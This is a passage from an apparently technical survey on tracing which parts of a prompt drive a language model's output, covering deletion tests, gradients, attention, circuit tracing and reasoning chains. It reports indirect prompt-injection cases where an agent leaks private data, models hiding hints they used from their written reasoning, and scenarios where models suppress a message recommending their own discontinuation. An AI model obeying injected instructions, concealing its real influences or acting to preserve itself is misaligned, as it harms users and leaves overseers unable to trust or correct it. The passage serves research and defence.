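The methods ranked the passages quite differently once the models had seen some of the material in training. Agreement between the rankings before and after that training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3. The scores from the three methods that use the answer's log-probability also shifted downwards.

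Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model also learned the material in training. That would be a fair requirement for a score that measures support. But a score that predicts the effect of deleting a passage should fall when the model can answer without it, so the changed rankings are not necessarily errors.

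The team also converted each method's scores into guesses about whether a passage came from the fine-tuning texts or the held-back ones, and this second result is harder to dismiss. The best method was right 52% of the time, when random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some held-back material may have been in the models' original training data, which would make some of the labels wrong. Even so, a low score isn't reliable evidence that a model had already learned something in training.

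The same study shows how common redundancy can be. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, gained as much accuracy from just the three passages ranked highest by a method called TracLLM as it did from the full context. Removing those three passages eliminated only 44% of the gain, presumably because the remaining three contained much of the same information.

### Deletions that change the remaining text

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" means John. The model's answer may then change because the text now contains a false statement about John, but the method attributes the change to the deleted sentence. Deleting single words often leaves ungrammatical text, so a drop in probability may partly reflect the model's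 reaction to broken English.

One option is to insert a placeholder instead of deleting. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything that could have stood in the same place. Their score for a prompt token is

A = log[ p(R | prompt) / (sum over t of p(R | prompt with t in that place) × p(t | rest of the prompt)) ]

where t runs over the whole vocabulary and the model itself supplies the probability of each replacement. Natural replacements dominate the average, so the text mostly stays fluent. But this is a different counterfactual from deletion. In "New York", the word "York" would score close to zero if the rest of the prompt made it almost certain, because the average would nearly always put "York" back.

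Holding the answer fixed while deleting parts of the prompt can hide a source. Suppose a model uses an article to write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence depends on the article, but the model can calculate the age from the birth year in its own first sentence, which stays in place during every deletion. An investigator who traces only the second sentence may therefore find no source. Tracing the birth year separately would identify the article.

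These problems affect the choice of which unit to remove. Sentences work reasonably well for articles. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead, the fitted formula predicted the effects of deletions less well, probably because an answer depends on many words and the words depend strongly on each other. For a system that retrieves documents, it makes sense to start with whole documents and split only the ones that matter. Instructions are often easier to divide by function than by punctuation. In the puzzle problem, for example, one part held all the numbers and another held the rule for converting units.

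### Finding the instruction that an agent followed

An attacker can hide instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an AI agent reads while it works, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. If an agent has done something it should not have, deleting parts of what it read and rerunning it can show which part was responsible.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on text with planted instructions. On Llama-3-8B, the planted text got the highest score in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack had worked. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, it came first in 90% of cases for attacks written by hand and 85% for attacks found by automated search, with only about 20 examples of each. In their summary, they claim more than 95% for both kinds of attack, but only the Llama result supports that. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town,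 and the top-scoring sentence mentioned a protester's suicide. That ranking was arguably correct, because the model refused even without the attack.

With agents, the behaviour to explain is usually an action, such as sending an email. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) traces actions in two stages. In one case, a user's agent retrieved an email that contained a hidden instruction and then sent private address data to a stranger. The method first scored each step of the agent's history, which identified the step that returned the email. It then scored the sentences within that step, and the hidden instruction scored much higher than the text around it.

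Agents legitimately depend on what they read, so a high score alone does not reveal an attack. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, deleting the bill prevents the payment, and the bill gets a high score even though nothing is wrong. *AttriGuard* (2026) therefore proposes a narrower test of whether the user's request would still justify the action if the retrieved text could supply evidence and details, such as an amount or an account number, but no new instructions. Paying the company on the bill would pass this test, but forwarding the user's address book to that company would not.

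The opposite mistake is to find an injected instruction and assume that it caused whatever the agent did. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of agent histories with annotated causes, includes a case in which a tool returned an injected instruction but the agent carried on with the user's task. The annotated cause is the user's request. In another case, the main cause of a leak was an instruction in the agent's persistent memory, and the tool calls between that instruction and the leak only carried it out. An investigator who deletes only recent tool results would miss this cause, so the units should include stored memory and earlier turns.

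## Following the prompt's influence through the model and its reasoning

A deletion test compares what goes into the model with what comes out. Other methods use the numbers the model computes in between. Some need far less computation than deletion tests, and some show the route by which a sentence affected the answer, which a deletion score can't. Because most of these methods describe a simplified version of the model, investigators still check their results with deletions and other interventions.

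### Gradients with respect to the prompt

The first thing a model does with a token is look up its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An investigator can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the answer's log-probability F with respect to the embedding e_i of each prompt token. Multiplying this gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives one score per token:

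gradient × input = e_i · ∂F/∂e_i

The score estimates how much F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant. A single backward pass scores every token in the prompt.

The assumption fails when the answer is already nearly certain. In the article where two sentences each state the answer, its probability is 0.90 with both sentences, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. If a and b scale the two sentences from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the probability is 0.10 + 0.78a + 0.78b − 0.76ab, then the slope for each sentence when both are fully present is 0.78 − 0.76 = 0.02. The gradient therefore gives each sentence the same low score as leave-one-out.

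Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline e′ to the actual prompt e:

IG_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂e_i dα

The scores add up to F(e) − F(e′), the difference in F between the prompt and the baseline. In the two-sentence example, each sentence's slope with both dials at α is 0.78 − 0.76α. This averages 0.40 as α goes from 0 to 1, which is each sentence's score and also its Shapley value. The match is exact only because the invented formula is so simple.

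In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses 20 steps and starts from the embedding of the end-of-text token. One weakness of the method is that it runs the model on inputs unlike any it was trained on. For example, an embedding halfway between the end-of-text token and "Paris" corresponds to no word. The choice of baseline also affects the scores.

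Walker and Ewetz tested the scores by deleting sentences from multi-step questions, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracking the probability of Llama 3 8B's original output. Better scores make the probability fall faster, which leaves a smaller area under the curve. The area was 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.34 for a method that replaces each sentence in turn and measures the effect. Testing by deletion probably favours the second method, but investigators usually want to predict the effect of a deletion.

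### Why raw attention weights mislead

Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each layer of a model has many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights, which sum to 1. Averaging the weights over all heads to measure influence can be misleading.

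A high attention weight shows that a head took a lot from a position, but not that the information affected the output. The information may have been negligible, or later layers may not have used it. After the first few layers, each position also holds information from other words, so a head that puts its weight on "He" may be retrieving "John" from the previous sentence.

Such problems led to a dispute, which Shilpika and colleagues recount. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the value of attention as an explanation depends on how one defines "explanation". If an explanation is meant to predict the effect of deletions, researchers can settle whether attention weights do this by measuring that effect.

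*Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses deletions to find which heads to trust. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. Its answer mentioned distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those three numbers in the report, while two other heads put high weights on apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

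The method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient θ:

score of part i = sum over layers ℓ and heads h of θ_ℓh × Attn_ℓh(i)

Attn_ℓh(i) is the total weight that the head puts on part i, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, made 32 versions of each with random parts deleted, and chose the values for which the summed scores of the remaining parts correlated best with the log-odds of the answer. This takes about 64,000 passes, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one pass.

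AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as a formula fitted separately to each example using many deletions, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. Coefficients from general instruction data worked about as well as those from the task at hand. AT2 forecasts ablation scores quickly, but it gives no further reason to believe that attention explains the model's behaviour. Since fine-tuning can change what a head does, it would be sensible to compare the forecasts with a few real deletions after any further training.

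### Tracing circuits of internal features

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to try to show the intermediate results a model computes on its way to an answer, which gradients and attention weights do not show. The method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are prompt tokens, internal features and possible next tokens, and the edges show how much each node contributes to later ones.

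The features are units in a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to substitute for part of the model. Besides its attention heads, each layer of the model has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The transcoder therefore imitates the MLP using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often say what one of these features responds to, such as mentions of France. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the model's internal state when active.

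*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains how to turn this into a "local replacement model" for one prompt:

1. Replace each MLP with its transcoder.
2. Add the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output on this prompt, as a constant error term.
3. Hold the attention weights constant, along with the factors by which the model rescales its internal state.

The replacement gives the same output as the original on this prompt, but not on others. With the active features also held fixed, everything between them is linear, so contributions can be added up. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes the same substitutions in an image generator.

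An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

a_s × (dec_s · J · enc_t)

where a_s is how active s is, dec_s is its decoder vector and enc_t is the encoder vector of t. J is a matrix that describes how a change in the internal state travels from s to t while the attention weights stay constant. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this breakdown into decoder, matrix and encoder. When s acts on t directly at the same position, J drops out. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the product of the two vectors is then the same for every prompt, and only the activity of s varies.

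Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country that contains Lyon is" with "Paris". Suppose also that a France feature has an activity of 4, and that the product in brackets is 0.6 for a feature that promotes the word "Paris". The edge between them then has a weight of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If the word "capital" contributes another 1.0 and the error terms 0.5, the Paris feature's total input is 3.9, and about 60% of it comes from the France feature.

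The graph so far describes the replacement model. To test whether it also holds for the original model, a researcher runs the prompt again on the original and switches the France feature off by subtracting 4 times its decoder vector from the internal state. Everything computed after that point can change, including the attention weights. If the graph is right, the Paris feature should weaken and "Paris" should become less probable. Replacing the France feature with a Germany feature is a stricter test, because the answer should then change to "Berlin". As a control, the researcher should also switch off an equally active feature that the graph does not connect to the answer, since almost any disturbance makes the original answer somewhat less likely.

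According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used two conditions to study whether models plan rhymes in advance. The features must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word. Without the second condition, a feature could accompany the plan without affecting the word.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

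Because the attention weights are held constant, the graph can show that information moved from "Lyon" to the end of the sentence, but not why a head attended to "Lyon". An instruction such as "use only the second document" may work mainly by changing which tokens heads attend to. The instruction's influence could then be missing from the graph, even though deleting the instruction would change the answer.

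The error terms are a second gap. They keep the output correct, but nobody can say what they represent, so a graph explains little when they supply most of the input. A graph of active features also omits any feature that the prompt has suppressed. If a reassuring sentence keeps a refusal feature inactive, the graph will not show this, even though it may be the whole reason the model complied.

Raw graphs are too large to read, so researchers discard the weaker edges and group related features by hand. Tools such as the open-source circuit-tracer and the website Neuronpedia help calculate and display the graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the grouping, and tests this on 15 reference graphs from one model. Its method ignores where each feature sits in the model and how the features are connected, although human investigators use both.

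One successor to the original method graphs only what further training has changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces how a reasoning model's new features interact through the base model's computation, and uses this to study why the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The features behind this hesitation received much of their input directly from tokens in the text, which suggests that they rely mostly on what the base model already represented. Earlier hesitations in the text also made another "Wait" more likely, apparently because the base model tends to repeat patterns.

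### When the prompt acts through written reasoning

Each feature graph explains a single next token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each written step. To explain the answer, an investigator also needs to know how the steps depend on the prompt and on each other.

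Let x be the prompt, c the reasoning written in response to it, and y the answer. Let x′ be the prompt with one sentence removed, and c′ the reasoning that the model writes for x′. Three comparisons separate the routes:

- Whole effect: p(y | x, c) − p(y | x′, c′)
- Effect with the reasoning held fixed: p(y | x, c) − p(y | x′, c)
- Effect of changing only the reasoning: p(y | x, c) − p(y | x, c′)

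Suppose the sentence's total effect is 0.8, its direct effect is 0.1, and its effect through the reasoning is 0.7. An investigator who deletes the sentence but leaves the reasoning in place will measure 0.1 and conclude that the sentence hardly mattered, missing its large effect through the reasoning. The two partial effects need not add up to the total. Because reasoning varies from sample to sample, each figure should be an average over several attempts.

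The birth-year example from the discussion of deletions has the same problem. Tracing only "He is 34 years old" back to the prompt misses the article's influence, which comes through the model's previous sentence.

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz published a way to follow such chains with any scoring method. It first scores the influence of each earlier piece of text on each generated piece, whether the earlier piece comes from the prompt or from the model's own output. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, which gives a matrix A whose rows for generated text sum to 1:

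A_ij = max(T_ij, 0) / sum over j of max(T_ij, 0)

Here T_ij is the raw score for the influence of piece j on piece i. The pieces can be tokens, but the experiments used sentences to save computation. These are invented values for the birth-year example, in a prompt that also states the current year:

| Generated sentence | Birth year in the article | Current year in the prompt | Unrelated sentence | "He was born in 1990" |
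|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1990" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | – |
| "He is 34 years old" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

The article is the main source of the sentence in the second row, even though its direct influence is only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the current year. The first sentence accounts for another 0.6, and 0.9 of the influence on the first sentence came from the article. This path adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the article's direct 0.1, for a total of 0.64. The current year stays at 0.30, and the unrelated sentence gets 0.06.

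With longer reasoning there are too many paths to list by hand. The matrix A² contains the total over all paths with two links, A³ over all paths with three, and so on. The total influence is therefore

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after a finite number of terms, because text can influence only what comes after it. To explain several output sentences at once, the method adds up their rows of Y.

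Walker and Ewetz compared following the paths with the usual practice of adding up only direct influences. They used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and arithmetic problems padded with copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence." They measured the fraction of relevant prompt sentences that received a score within 50% of an equal share. Following the paths improved this fraction in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, by 40% on average. When Llama 3 3B was scored by replacing sentences, the fraction rose from 0.24 to 0.42. The best result was 0.64, so more than a third of the relevant sentences still scored too high or too low. Following the paths always did better in the deletion tests.

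Because the normalisation makes every row sum to 1, the prompt always receives a total influence of 1 on each generated sentence. A model that drew the answer from its training and hardly used the prompt would get the same total as one that copied the answer from the prompt. The scores measure how influence is divided among the parts of the prompt, but not how much the prompt influenced the sentence overall. Running the model with the whole context removed, as in deletion methods, would distinguish the two cases.

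Setting negative scores to zero hides any step that counted against the final answer. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores and leaving the rows unnormalised, but the values grew out of control along long chains and changed sign repeatedly. They describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a picture of the model's internal computation.

AT2 can supply the last link in such a chain, from the model's reasoning to its final response. In a test on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, it scored each sentence of the reasoning by its influence on the response. The scores again predicted the effects of deleting sentences about as well as formulas fitted separately to each example.

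### Hints that models use but do not mention

A simpler method is to ask the model what influenced it, or to read its reasoning. To test how well this works, experimenters plant a known influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. The hint might be a user's opinion, a visual pattern in the examples, or an answer key hidden in the metadata. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how often its written reasoning mentions the hint.

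Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025, with six types of hint. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

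Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using the same six types of hint on 498 questions. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure. Models were least likely to mention consistency hints (35.5%) and hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%).

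Part of the gap between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures may come from how the researchers decided what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between some classifiers was close to chance. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one acknowledges hints more often, although classification alone can't explain a range as wide as 40% to 90%.

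A simple keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. The gap might also exist just because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### Is an unmentioned hint a false account?

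Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be incomplete without being false, because a short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over billions of parameters. In their main experiments, on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the usual test classified at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. But when they replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint. They also separated the routes, as in the three comparisons above, and found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it.

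They then sampled the reasoning repeatedly and measured how often at least one of k attempts mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the figure for Gemma 3 4B approached 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

The 90% is less reassuring than it looks, because a model can reach it while rarely mentioning the hint in any single attempt. If the chance of a mention is q on every attempt, the chance of at least one in 16 is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶, which is 89% when q is only 0.13. Someone monitoring a model normally reads one piece of reasoning, which at that rate would omit the hint about seven times in eight. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove the account false, but an incomplete account can hide the cause from the reader just as well as a false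 one.

### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

One task in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026) divides a prompt into three components and removes each in turn to find which removal most often changes the model's answer. A separate query then asks the model directly which component that would be.

The puzzle problem described earlier is one of its examples. The prompt included the numbers, the conversion to hours, and an instruction to give a smaller answer than the model had calculated. Claude Opus 4.7 named this instruction, the component that looked most like an attempt to influence it, as the strongest influence. But the model had ignored the instruction in all five original samples, and removing it changed nothing, whereas removing the conversion to hours changed every answer.

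In another case, the researchers added a false note to a simple calculation, giving a person's weight as 497 pounds when the problem implied 498. GPT-5.5 changed its answer in 9 of 10 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10 of 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3 of 10. When shown both versions of the problem in a separate query, all three predicted they would ignore the note.

Six leading models averaged about 81% on the component task, but always naming the same component also scores well if that component is usually the right choice. The study therefore subtracts the score of the best constant guess. It also samples only one answer per version of the prompt by default, so two components often tie, and the scoring accepts either. After the subtraction, the best of 18 models averaged 0.147 over nine tasks of this kind, on a scale where 0 means no better than the constant guess and 1 is the maximum.

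Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the scores of three open-weight models. To test whether the models had special access to themselves, the researchers also had them predict each other's behaviour. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did. One other pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction, but there was no consistent pattern. A good prediction may therefore reflect general knowledge of how language models behave, and asking another capable model could be just as useful.

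### When a model's account counts as evidence

A model bases its answer partly on the reasoning it writes first, so an investigator can edit that reasoning and measure the effect. An explanation that the model gives afterwards is a separate output with its own causes. It played no part in producing the answer, so the only way to check it is to change the prompt and run the original task again.

How much weight to give a model's account also depends on whether it mentions the suspected influence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a hint changed an answer. Assume also that the model mentions hints 39% of the time when they change its answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did for Chen and colleagues, and 5% of the time when they don't (an invented figure). By Bayes' rule, a mention raises the probability that the hint mattered from 50% to 89%, while silence lowers it only to 39%.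 With Young's rate of 74.8% in place of the first figure, silence would lower it to 21%. A mention is fairly strong evidence at either rate, but the value of silence as evidence depends heavily on how often that model mentions that kind of influence.

Nobody has measured that rate for most real influences, so a model's explanation is best used as a suggestion of what to test. If an assistant says it refused because of a warning in the system prompt, the developer can remove the warning, sample new answers, and compare the refusal rate with the rate after removing another passage of similar length.

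## Finding which features of prompts change behaviour in general

Removing a warning from one system prompt shows how that warning affected the assistant's responses to that prompt. To find out whether warnings generally make an assistant refuse more often, a developer has to add and remove them across many prompts. The same applies to other features, such as wording, format, language, the order of the parts, the role the prompt gives the model, the stakes it describes, and signs that the conversation is a test.

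### Designing the experiment

The simplest design changes one feature at a time. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes scenarios built this way. One version includes a note that points to the harmful action. The next omits the note, so the model has to work out the action from the same facts. A third also leaves every message unopened, so the model has to find the facts first. If the rate of harm falls from one version to the next, the change between them was responsible, but that change might not matter as much with the other features set differently. In the earlier 2×2 example, stating a belief raised agreement by 60 points after fine-tuning but had no effect before it.

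A factorial design varies all the features at once. Twelve features with two settings each have 4,096 combinations, but running them all is unnecessary. If the software picks each setting at random, about half of the runs contain a warning, and the other features are on average equally common in runs with and without one. Each run therefore provides evidence about every feature.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used this design at the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it. They varied 12 features and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. To estimate the effects, they fitted the formula

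log[p / (1 − p)] = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where p is the probability of the unsanctioned action, b is a baseline for the model and scenario, and c_i is the effect of feature F_i. Raising e to the power of an effect gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 takes a rate from about 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. The formula assumes that effects add up on this scale. An effect that needs two features at once requires an extra term for the combination.

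The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and the humans' goals, telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Clear effects of goals and goal conflicts went in the expected direction in 92% of cases. Irrelevant filler text had less consistent effects, increasing unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reducing it in Meta's and hardly affecting Google's.

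Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but with a conflict they often asked the user for clarification instead. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour, though Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have been reasonable caution.

### Separating effects from noise

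A rate of 20% measured on 200 replies is typically off by about 3 percentage points, as in the earlier example. The difference between two such rates, one with a warning in the prompt and one without, has a standard error of √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 4 points, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

Sampling more replies reduces this error, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on the wording. If the effect of a warning varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test of one wording will typically be off by about 10 points, however many replies the developer samples. Averaging over 25 wordings reduces the typical error to about 2 points.

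Comparisons between models have the same problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a method that uses a model's internal activations to measure how strongly it recognises a test. In every model family in the study, this score could correlate positively or negatively with model size, depending on how the prompts were worded. The ranking of the models changed with the prompt, so averaging over prompts could fix the comparison, but adding more test questions would not.

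Searching for a behaviour before studying it creates another error. Suppose a researcher tries 100 versions of a scenario, each with a true misbehaviour rate of 1%, and runs each 50 times. The worst version will typically show misbehaviour in about three runs, or 6%. If the researcher then removes a threat from that version and reruns it, the measured rate will probably fall towards 1% even if the threat had no effect.

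Järviniemi and colleagues warn against this because they had to adjust their own scenarios before they saw enough unsanctioned behaviour to study. To limit the problem, they tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. That makes the comparison between features fairer, but they still selected the scenarios for producing misbehaviour, and models may behave quite differently in ordinary use.

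### How much format matters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details of prompts that should not affect meaning, such as capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. They tried 10 formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction tuning. In two comparisons between models, when one model led by at least 2 points in one format, changing the format put the other ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

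The spread always includes some noise, because it compares the highest score with the lowest, and both are partly due to chance. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 50% and were each tested on 1,000 separate questions, the gap between best and worst would average about 5 points. Using the same questions for every format makes this gap smaller. Chance may therefore explain some of the median spread, but it can't explain a spread of 76 points.

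*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the listed answers, which can mark a model wrong if it would have phrased the right answer differently. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

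This probably also explains part of the 2023 result, since Sclar and colleagues mainly scored answers by comparing probabilities. It is unclear how much it explains, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

A model's accuracy can stay stable across prompt templates even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, some templates produced a correct answer and others a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. People can mostly ignore this variation when choosing between models, but they need to account for it when explaining a single answer.

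A model judge can introduce its own errors. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring how sensitive such judges are to the wording of their instructions.

Small changes to a prompt may matter more for behaviours that fine-tuning has recently added. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. They added random tokens to the end of eight questions in 200 ways and had a judge score 30 replies to each version for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The average spread per question was between 52 and 74 points, depending on the model.

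If "spread" means the gap between the highest and lowest averages, much of it may be noise. With a standard deviation of 40 points between single replies, 200 averages of 30 replies would span about 40 points by chance. But measurements of the base model's internal activations, fitted on other prompts, predicted which additions would raise the score, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, which would be hard to explain if the tokens had no effect.

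### What examples in the prompt teach

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. For a classification task, each example pairs a text with a label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy. The set of possible labels, the kind of text and the overall format mattered more than whether each label was correct.

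*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that the labels in a prompt's examples can strongly limit which answers a model gives. Six base models of up to 8 billion parameters classified descriptions as "dog" or "cat" after seeing eight labelled examples. With balanced labels, they got 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight labels were "cat", they got at most 12% right. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

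Liu treats this as a failure, but a person who saw eight descriptions with nonsense labels would probably answer with a nonsense label too. The result fits the 2022 finding, because random labels still show the model both valid answers. Meaningful labels also help it recognise the task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illegal promotion online, found that labels such as "gambling" worked substantially better than abstract ones, whatever the number of examples.

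Worked examples in a prompt mostly teach recent models how to format their answers to mathematics problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common test software took the last number in a reply as the answer, although the prompt told models to put the answer in a box. Examples appeared to help because they led models to end their replies with the answer. Once the team corrected the software, examples no longer improved the reasoning of models such as Qwen2.5-72B, and replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B did reason better with examples.

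Examples can also convey a persona. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes or no to statements as a psychopath, a narcissist or a similar character would. They then measured the probability that the model would give the character's answer to a new statement. With more exchanges, the probability rose slowly, then fast, then levelled off.

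Their explanation treats each example as evidence about which character is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the character after N examples are the initial log-odds plus the evidence, which grows more slowly than N:

log[p / (1 − p)] = initial log-odds + γN^(1−α)

For instance, if the initial probability is 1%, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5 (invented values), the probability rises to 9% after 8 examples, 48% after 32 and 99% after 128. A safety test that stops at 8 examples would therefore miss most of the effect. Bigelow and colleagues measured choices between "Yes" and "No", which may not predict what the model would do in a long conversation.

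Afonin and colleagues, in a preprint first posted in October 2025, reported that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model misaligned more broadly. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data has a similar effect, but the resulting behaviour need not be the same. Li, Dai and colleagues compared four models after three treatments, using ordinary user prompts:

| Treatment | Average harmfulness (0–100) | Correlation between harmfulness and distance from the fine-tuning data |
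|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Eight examples of evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |
| A system prompt that tells the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |

Distance here means how differently the base model internally represents a prompt and the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned models were more harmful on prompts close to their training data, but the models given evil examples were not. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona. However, the eight examples were not taken from the fine-tuning data, which weakens the comparison. The average for the system prompt also combines very different results across models, from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma.

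Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared putting facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt with fine-tuning it on the same facts. In one dataset, each fact named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly always right when the dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers during training. The difference was smaller for other kinds of inference, and almost disappeared for categories about which the data gave only one fact. A developer who tries out examples in a prompt therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on them will have the same effect.

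### Searching for rare behaviours

Random prompts may never produce a rare behaviour. If it doesn't appear in n independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 samples, that is 0.03%, or 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

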